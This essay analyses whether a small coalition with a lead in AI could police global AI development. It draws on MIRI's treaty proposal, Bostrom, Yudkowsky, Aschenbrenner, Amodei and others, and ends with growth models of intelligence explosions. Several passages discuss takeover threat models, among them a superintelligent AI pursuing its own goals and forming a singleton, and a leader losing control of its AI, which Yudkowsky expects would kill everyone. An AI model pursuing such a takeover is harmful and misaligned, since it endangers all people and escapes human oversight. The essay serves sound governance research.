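# Whether a lead in AI would let a small coalition police the world

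## What policing the world with an AI lead would require

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but OpenAI, Meta and China's Alibaba all name it, or something close to it, as a goal. Many researchers and the heads of some AI companies think it could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. A government that shares this fear can stop its own laboratories, but it would still have to worry about those in other countries.

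Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They propose an agreement that aims to include every country. Other strategists think an agreement that broad is unnecessary. Under what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the first to build sufficiently advanced AI could stop all other programmes by threat or by force.

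The coalition is the state or few states that hold the most advanced AI and would enforce a rule against dangerous development. An outsider is any state, company or group that has not accepted the rule. The lead is how far one side's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. If a rival's best model in September matches the leader's best model from March, the lead is six months. Policing means detecting forbidden AI development by outsiders, deterring it with threats, and disabling it when threats fail.

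### Detecting, deterring, disabling

A coalition policing AI would have to find a prohibited project before it finishes training its model. Developers train a model by running data through specialised chips for weeks or months, which sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) to train, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a method for proving to a foreign government that no copy remains. During training, the coalition can act against the building where the chips are running, but a month after training ends, the weights may be anywhere. The coalition would also have to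 avoid mistaking an innocent data centre for a guilty one, since the next step may be an attack.

Deterrence succeeds when outsiders never start a prohibited project. Barnett notes that states must believe both that violations will be detected and that consequences will follow, so weak detection also makes the threat less credible. The Substack essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once the other side knows of them. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a public capability. A hidden way into a rival's training cluster looks more like a covert one, because the rival would close it after learning of it from a threat. Cyber tools may therefore be better for disabling a project than for deterring one. Some people do not respond to threats at all. In *The Vulnerable World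 Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would not be enough even if every perpetrator were certain to be punished.

Disabling covers whatever the coalition does after it finds a project. Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and leave room for members to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project by other means. To succeed, the coalition has to stop the project for longer than it needs to find it and hit it again, and it has to be willing to keep accepting the consequences. Barnett concedes that leaders might be reluctant to use military force, but expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would also be worried enough to follow through. That is plausible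 for a coalition that has stopped its own development, but much less so for one that continues while forbidding others to, because its conduct gives no sign that it believes in the danger.

### One rule, enforced on everyone

Two terms from Bostrom recur in the literature, and both describe something larger than policing. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), which summarises a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, describes a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent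 machine, or conceivably a moral code that everybody followed and enforced.

Such superiority could come from an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing once AI does most of the work of improving AI. If this happened quickly, the first side to enter it might be far ahead of its rivals before they could react. If it took months or years, several projects might go through it side by side, with none far ahead.

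A coalition that polices the world controls less than one that dominates it. It enforces one rule and can leave taxes, borders and religion alone. Bostrom sketches a similar singleton, a machine that would enforce only certain background conditions and that people would hardly notice in daily life.

Policing does, however, require wider coverage than domination. If a single dangerous system anywhere threatens everyone, a policing power cannot tolerate an unruly province the way a dominant power can. Bostrom imagines a biotechnology with which one malicious user could kill billions, and writes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to control its citizens' use of it, however admirable that state was in other respects.

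The policing would also have to last. In Bostrom's scheme, a vulnerability begins with a discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable, so if no protection is possible, it is permanent. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had a years-long record of solved problems, which they acknowledge could take decades. A coalition would therefore have to be able to win a confrontation in, say, the fifteenth year as well as the first, against outsiders who have had all that time to study its methods.

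*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a reason to doubt that a coalition could police the world without coming to dominate it. The essay redefines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability, together with the plausible political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own, arguing that whoever can do that will eventually dominate the world. This argument depends heavily on the coalition continuing its own development. A coalition that held itself to its own rule, as the members of the MIRI agreement would, could keep the gap roughly where it was. One that went on building would still come to dominate, though more slowly, and outsiders can predict this. Political will matters too, because a democracy gains no advantage from a weapon or a method of policing that no democracy would ever use.

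### Three kinds of outsider

How much technological superiority a coalition needs depends on its opponents. The EA Forum page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The outsiders a coalition would have to police fall into roughly three kinds.

The hardest state to police would be one with nuclear weapons and its own AI laboratories and chip industry. For a coalition led by the United States, that means China, and for a Chinese coalition, the United States. Such a state can do without the coalition's exports and hide work at military sites closed to foreigners. It also has second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, so any attempt to disable its capabilities would risk nuclear escalation. It might also act before the coalition does. *AI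 Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage the rival's projects before that happened.

A state that has to buy its chips is easier to pressure, since the coalition or its friends control the supply. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might work on a small number of such states. But cutting off sales stops only future deliveries, and the state keeps the chips it already has. States that expect a ban may stockpile, and smuggled chips don't appear in sales records. Barnett also points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, because a country with a tiny share of the world's total may still have enough for one large training run.

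Some states fall between these two. Russia, for instance, has the warheads without a comparable chip industry.

The remaining kind of outsider is a company or small group that starts from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Somebody else has already paid for the training, so this outsider needs neither a large data centre nor a large staff. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, very large projects might be easy to monitor, while small ones designed for secrecy from the outset would be hard to trace. Sanctions and missiles also work poorly against a dozen people in a friendly city. The local police have to act, so the coalition needs the host government's cooperation, and a host that refuses becomes one of the other kinds of outsider.

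### A small coalition or a broad treaty

A small coalition can act faster and keep secrets better, because fewer governments have to agree and fewer learn what its intelligence services can see or how its cyber tools work. Even the MIRI proposal, which seeks global membership, starts with an executive council of only the United States and China, because the agreement is more flexible when fewer parties must approve changes. Sharing the AI itself is especially risky because a member could defect and start its own project. A commenter on KatjaGrace's summary, recounting Bostrom, observed that a member who defects from a nuclear-sharing project still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, while one who defects from an AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

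The smaller the coalition, the more outsiders it has to monitor without their cooperation. Parties to a treaty declare their chips, admit inspectors and let them interview researchers. Barnett cites a precedent between enemies, the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites. Outsiders to a treaty have no such obligations, so the coalition has to rely on spies, satellites and trade records.

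A coalition's membership probably matters more than its size. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition that included both the United States and China could attract or suppress nearly everyone else. They are less confident about a coalition of the United States and its allies, where China would be the main outsider.

### What goes into frontier AI

Developers need four inputs to build a frontier model, and each gives a coalition something to watch or withhold. Barnett gives the fullest recent account of them. He also co-wrote the MIRI agreement, so the two sources only weakly corroborate each other, though both take their figures largely from other researchers.

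Developers train and run AI on computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that includes or influences those firms can count new chips as they leave the factory, and can refuse to sell the chips or the machines that make them. Rivals cannot easily build their own supply chain, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Chips already sold and scattered are much harder to track.

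Most of the world's AI computing power, weighted by performance, sits in relatively few large data centres. These use a lot of electricity and occupy large buildings, so they can be detected to some degree through satellite images, power infrastructure and purchase records. They can also be physically attacked. The MIRI draft bases its rule on these data centres. It would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10^22. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. Distributed training could make computing power harder to control, because it spreads one run over many small sites that each look harmless. Internet providers might spot the traffic between the sites, though Barnett suspects that a competent adversary could disguise it.

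Algorithms, the methods by which developers turn compute into capability, are the hardest input for a coalition to withhold, because they spread through published papers and in people's heads. Better algorithms also weaken control over compute by reducing how much of it a given capability requires. Estimates of that reduction range from 3 to 60 times a year. The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A training run that uses 100,000 such chips today would have to shrink by a factor of 6,250 to fit under that limit without taking longer. That would take about eight years at the lowest estimated rate and a little over two at the highest. Neither rate is certain to hold that long, and progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design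 behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Because algorithms can improve this much, they want to restrict research as well as chips. A coalition that left outside research alone would have to look for smaller sites every year.

The same paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. A government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without their colleagues noticing. A coalition can follow their movements, offer them jobs or, with their government's consent, interview them. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate. If AI systems take over the research, an observer could learn little from the number of skilled people, and an outsider with enough chips to run such systems could do without those people.

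### Four conditions

A small coalition could police AI development by relying on its lead only if four conditions held at once. They may hold for some kinds of outsiders but not others.

1. The lead is large. The coalition's AI must be far enough ahead to do things that outsiders cannot counter, and a gap of some months on a test of mathematics or programming does not establish that.
2. The lead lasts as long as the danger does, while methods spread and outsiders copy, buy, steal or discover what they lack.
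3. The lead converts into detecting, deterring and disabling. Critics of the decisive-advantage idea object that new weapons take physical experiments, power and time as well as intelligence, and that armed forces must then learn to use them.
4. Outsiders accept the enforcement, or the coalition can impose it on them at a cost that its own governments and publics will bear for years.

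## The argument that a decisive lead makes a large coalition unnecessary

If a lead in AI could satisfy all four conditions, the coalition would not have to persuade the rest of the world of anything. Several writers have argued along these lines, but they tend to leave out some of the steps. Pieced together from their texts, the argument is roughly this:

1. Developers can build AI far stronger than today's, within years rather than generations.
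2. One state or small coalition builds it first, and its rivals stay behind long enough for it to act.
3. The coalition keeps control of what it has built.
4. The AI gives the coalition the power to find and stop outside projects, including those of a rival only slightly behind.
5. The coalition uses this power to police others, and outsiders give way or cannot prevent it.

If all five premises are true, the coalition needs nobody else's consent beforehand, and a broad treaty is convenient at most. Reasoning alone can show that the conclusion follows and catch a missing premise, but it can't establish how many months of lead are enough, how fast rivals copy the leader, or how well a threat works. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But they aren't independent, because a fast intelligence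 explosion would make the leader more likely to pull away and less likely to stay in control.

Two published reconstructions cover most of this argument, though both concern the case for racing rather than for policing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing too. Mateusz, writing on LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that such a technology is possible at all from three stronger ones: that it would be good for the United States to have it,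 that the United States can get it soon, and that racing for it is the best course even after rivals react. Neither list includes a step about policing, presumably because a state that dominated the world could forbid whatever it liked. But policing needs wider coverage than domination does, so the last two premises need their own argument.

### One project pulls ahead

Bostrom gave the best-known early version of this argument. In *Superintelligence* he observes that important technologies have usually reached a second country a few months to a few years after the first. The leading AI project would therefore need to complete its intelligence explosion in less time than that to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He then asks whether the leader would use its advantage to suppress competitors and form a singleton. His test case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United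 States could have threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, or it could have given up its monopoly in exchange for a world authority with a mandate to stop proliferation. It proposed something like the second option, and the Soviet Union refused.

Bostrom lists reasons why people holding such an advantage might not use it. They may be unsure that they have it, follow rules that forbid conquest, care little for power beyond a certain point, or fail to coordinate with each other. He thinks these reasons apply much less to a superintelligent machine pursuing its own goals. The claim that the advantage would lead to a singleton is therefore more convincing when the AI itself takes over than when a few governments do. He treats outsiders mostly as competitors whom the leader overtakes, and he does not work out how the leader would handle one with nuclear weapons.

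*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* starts from the danger rather than the lead. Bostrom argues that some technologies would destroy civilisation by default unless the world had two capacities it now lacks. One is preventive policing, a state's ability to watch its citizens closely enough to stop almost any of them in time. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on the gravest matters. To illustrate the first, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that stream to computers, which alert human officers to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building the system, and he warns that a despot could use it.

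That paper makes a much stronger case that policing is needed than that a few states could provide it. AI could interpret the recordings, but it could not make people wear the tags if their government refused. A rule against large training runs would require far less surveillance, as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips. If a dozen people could do it with ordinary hardware, something like the tags might be the only way to prevent it.

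In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. He argues that while few developers have such an AI, one of them must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one, which he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that uses tiny machines to burn all GPUs. He says he does not advocate this and offers it only to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks a weak AI could not perform any pivotal act.

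The outsiders in this scenario are everyone who owns advanced chips, and nobody asks for their consent. Yudkowsky can ignore their resistance because he assumes an AI strong enough to make it irrelevant. But he doesn't think its makers would control it. He expects the first AI that strong to kill them and everyone else, because nobody will have learned to align it in time. He is therefore describing what a lead would have to achieve, while doubting that it can. MIRI now argues for a worldwide agreement instead.

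### A coalition of democracies pulls ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applies the argument to states. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he predicts that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had time to dig in, but the ground war took 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, citing guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights.

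He thinks superintelligence would quickly open a gap of that size, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then mass-produce the weapons. He adds that the leader could probably also destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any party could break out and win. He thinks an alliance of democracies should instead use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accept non-proliferation and safety rules in return for a promise of noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits. The plan's weak point is the period before the offer.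 Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that states will have a big incentive to disable enemy clusters before anyone pulls irreversibly away, but he gives no reason why China would wait.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a gentler form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would seek a clear, even if temporary, lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the AI to gain robust military superiority and share the benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. Isolated adversaries would eventually find it better to take the same bargain than to fight. Amodei did not explain how large the military advantage would have to be, or what the coalition would do about an adversary that preferred isolation.

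Amodei and Aschenbrenner both think that a small coalition is enough to begin with, and that most of the world will join later on the coalition's terms. Aschenbrenner's precedent, the nuclear non-proliferation regime, does not fit this sequence very well. He credits the regime to American leadership and, ultimately, American military power, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while each could destroy the other.

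### Would a small lead be enough?

The most direct objection, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that AI progress may be too continuous for a small lead to be decisive. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, proponents seem to picture a level at which an AI defeats everything weaker, including an AI from the level just below. But an AI at level 30 may overwhelm a rival at level 15 and still have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Very advanced AI would plausibly beat a country with today's AI, but that is little evidence that it would beat a country only six months behind.

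If AI packs a century of military progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years at the old pace. A one-year lead would then fall well short of the American advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and a two-year lead would barely match it. Aschenbrenner says "less than a decade", which helps his case somewhat, but progress would have to be at least twenty times as fast as before for a single year to suffice. Iraq was also not about to acquire American weapons, whereas a rival two years behind would reach the leader's present level in two years. The coalition would have to turn its research into weapons, deploy them and win within that time.

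The war differed from policing in other ways. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its army sat in open desert, where better sensors and longer range helped most. The coalition wanted only to drive it out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein's government in power. Keeping that government from building forbidden weapons took inspectors years, and that task resembles policing AI more than the 100-hour ground war does. The coalition was not small either, as more than thirty countries took part, with the authorisation of the UN Security Council.

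Mateusz cites other wars to argue that great superiority does not guarantee control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three interventions as failures. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have used Stone Age weapons to drive off visitors, though he concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. These cases are stronger evidence against domination than against policing. In Afghanistan the United States was trying to sustain a government, and a coalition that only wanted to keep a country from running large data centres would have an easier job. Policing would be harder if the forbidden work could be done in an ordinary office.

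A lead in AI models may also not produce a lead in weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. The essay describes a Chinese strategy of accepting that gap and applying weaker AI sooner in factories, drones and missile targeting. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should be ignored. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that slow progress in robotics may delay the mass production of weapons.

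Proponents can reply that all this describes ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, which might shut down an opponent's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. Levels 15 and 30 would then be a few months apart. This is a good answer if progress is that fast and physical obstacles matter as little as he supposes. Researchers can measure both. They can track whether the gap between leader and follower is growing. They can also have a leading model attack systems defended by a model six months older and see how often it succeeds.

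### Would rivals stay behind for long enough?

A state that falls behind can catch up at once by stealing the leader's model weights, provided it has the skill and the chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a developer at the highest level can withstand the top-priority operations of a well-resourced state. They write that AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025, and that no quick fix would get them to four or five within a few months. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation.

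Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger. He wrote in 2024 that China could trivially infiltrate American laboratories, and that someone could explain the main algorithmic recipe for a frontier model in an hour-long call. He proposes locking down the laboratories. But secrecy on that scale takes time to establish, so the leader would have to start well before the AI became decisive. Secrecy may also slow the leader's own research, since developers could no longer talk freely with colleagues.

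Rivals may also carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to threaten, or fire missiles at the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the incentive to attack grows as the decisive moment approaches. They acknowledge that AI might improve cyber defence enough to shut rivals out, and that governments may hesitate to bomb a competitor's data centre, so they claim only that a decisive advantage is less likely than proponents of the idea suppose. In Bostrom's framing, the leader has to complete the intelligence explosion, convert it into usable power and carry out the first enforcement before its rivals catch up.

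### Would the coalition still control its AI?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He wrote that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but that this is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes it. He argued that nobody knows how to control an AI strong enough to give the coalition military superiority, so building one would give the AI control of the world.

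If he is right, the size of the lead does not matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same point against the reply that appeals to an intelligence explosion. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage only while it controls the AI, and an explosion driven at full speed makes losing control more likely. Mateusz makes a related point. An AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reliably reorder world politics in one side's favour, so AI could become that destructive well before it let a coalition police the world.

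Aschenbrenner answers that a longer lead gives a coalition more time for safety. A coalition two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check its systems, while one only two months ahead could not. This is reasonable, but each month of pausing lets the rival catch up by a month, and the coalition's power to police depends on the rival staying far behind. If a coalition with a one-year lead paused for six months, it would have six months left in which to intimidate everyone else into compliance.

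Unlike the size of the lead, the amount of time that safety requires can't yet be measured, and estimates differ widely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He thinks that no realistic lead is long enough and that some form of agreement with China is probably necessary.

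### Would outsiders give way?

In two LessWrong posts of 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the idea that a pivotal act should be unilateral. He accepts that the world may need a pivotal outcome, a lasting change after which nobody can build dangerous AI, but denies that one developer must bring it about by force. He argues that an organisation that plans to shut down all the others gives them reason to distrust it and to hurry, and gives its own staff reason to fear what their colleagues might do with such power. He prefers a "pivotal process" in which many institutions take part. For example, a leading developer might use its AI to demonstrate the danger convincingly, and governments would then regulate.

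Defenders of pivotal acts doubt that governments would respond in time. They pointed out that after two years of Covid-19, governments had still not banned gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. If five more developers can destroy the world within two years, a slow government response may be no better than none. Critch's objection is somewhat weaker when the coalition consists of elected governments instead of a private laboratory, because courts and parliaments can restrain them. But it is just as strong when other states raise it, since approval by Congress gives China no more reason to trust an American plan to disable its data centres.

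Rivals may also start racing because the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice as a table of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters. Supporters of racing assume that a state scores 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

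Their own numbers only partly support that. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a state unsure of its rival would still race. Their better argument is that the rival's choice is not fixed. One side's racing persuades the other that it must race too, and deterrence and cooperation can change the calculation. Mateusz likewise found that the Chinese government, as of early 2025, showed no particular eagerness to race for domination, and he feared that an American project would provoke a race.

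If the race happens, the leader might gain a great deal without becoming dominant. Mateusz describes an America that could win a war against a large alliance, but with sizeable losses, or that negotiates from a strong position but still has to compromise. Much of the literature skips this case, though it may be the most likely one. A coalition with this kind of lead could probably intimidate a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would have to bargain with a nuclear-armed rival, and its lead would be one of the things they negotiated over.

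### What proponents want now

Amodei's position has moved towards bargaining. His September 2026 essay proposes independent evaluators inside the AI companies, then common limits among democratic countries, and then that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of cooperation he envisages with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him calling a pause agreement "unlikely" and asking democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", to give them breathing room.

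Amodei still wants to hold China back in the meantime. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he restates the aim as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

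In the 2024 essay, the lead was supposed to get adversaries to negotiate after the coalition had become militarily superior. In 2026 it serves mainly to let democracies slow down without falling behind, and cooperation starts while China is still close. The small size of the lead may explain part of the change. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up and a weak source, paraphrases the November essay as putting American laboratories rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At Aschenbrenner's rate of ten years of military progress per calendar year, a lead of six to 12 months equals five to ten years of progress, well under the gap of 1991.

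The New Indian Express article finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible if export controls slow China by more than the democracies slow themselves, which would have to be measured. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and that the risk of losing it is therefore a weaker objection to a pause. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing while looking for ways to slow China down.

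Beijing's first response was hostile. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". China can also retaliate, for instance by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need, a risk that NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes as the main constraint on Washington. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Aschenbrenner also expected pressure to end in a deal, but wanted to offer it only after the United States was certain to win.

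## Growth models: whether a lead of months widens or closes

Whether the United States or anyone else could be certain of winning depends partly on whether a lead of a few months widens or closes once AI does most AI research. Economists and forecasters have tried to answer this with equations, mostly adapted from theories of economic growth. Nobody can tell from these equations whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they show which quantities the answer depends on.

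### When AI does the research on AI

Suppose that AI systems have taken over all the work of improving AI software, and that the number of chips stays fixed. When the software's efficiency doubles, meaning an AI gets twice as much work done with the same compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes less than twice the research effort of the last one, the larger workforce finishes it sooner, and progress speeds up without any new chips. If each doubling takes more than twice the effort, it takes longer than the one before, and progress slows.

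Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as an equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant that depends on the number of chips. λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23%. With the two values swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 19%.

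A follower that has the same chips and methods but is six months behind goes through the same stages as the leader six months later, so the lead stays six months in calendar time. But a six-month lead means a larger gap in efficiency when progress is faster. The leader is always about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower if efficiency doubles every 12 months, and 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month.

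When progress accelerates, this ratio grows. The table shows an extreme case, in which ideas don't get harder to find (λ = 1, β = 0) and each doubling takes half as long as the last: 12 months, then six, then three.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's efficiency | Efficiency of a follower six months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
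| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The equation gives infinity at month 24, so something has to stop the process before then. Ord points to the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce a better one. He proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but better training takes months, and a successor to today's lithography machines could take decades. He doubts that any of these times can shrink indefinitely.

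Ord thinks an explosion might therefore go through phases. Growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time could fall no further, and level off as the software approached some ceiling. If a leader and a follower both went through these phases, the ratio between them would grow, hold steady, and then shrink, because the follower would reach the ceiling six months after the leader. The coalition's advantage would then be temporary, though it might last if some limitation made the follower's AI stall earlier, which Ord considers possible.

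### Whether the condition holds

The best available estimate is that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three numbers: how much software progress a given increase in research effort yields, how much research effort rises as AI improves, and how much AI capability rises as software becomes more efficient. Progress sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They calculate that this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, and think it has been rising. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it depends on the accuracy of those reports. In a note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI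 models, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Test results are also inconclusive on whether AI progress has sped up. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even a steady trend would be weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to later improvements that add up to more than itself. In that model, a developer can pass 1 before the acceleration becomes visible, and progress can also be rapid below 1.

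Forecasts of how much automating AI research would speed up progress differ widely. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that an explosion set off by fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of current progress into one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. But Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously.

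The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts his article *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest sceptical pieces. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among critics who think that predictions of an explosion depend on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth. Economic history partly supports them. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. But better AI may do AI research, whereas better wheat does not do agricultural research, so the history of wheat tells us more about β than about whether the whole loop accelerates.

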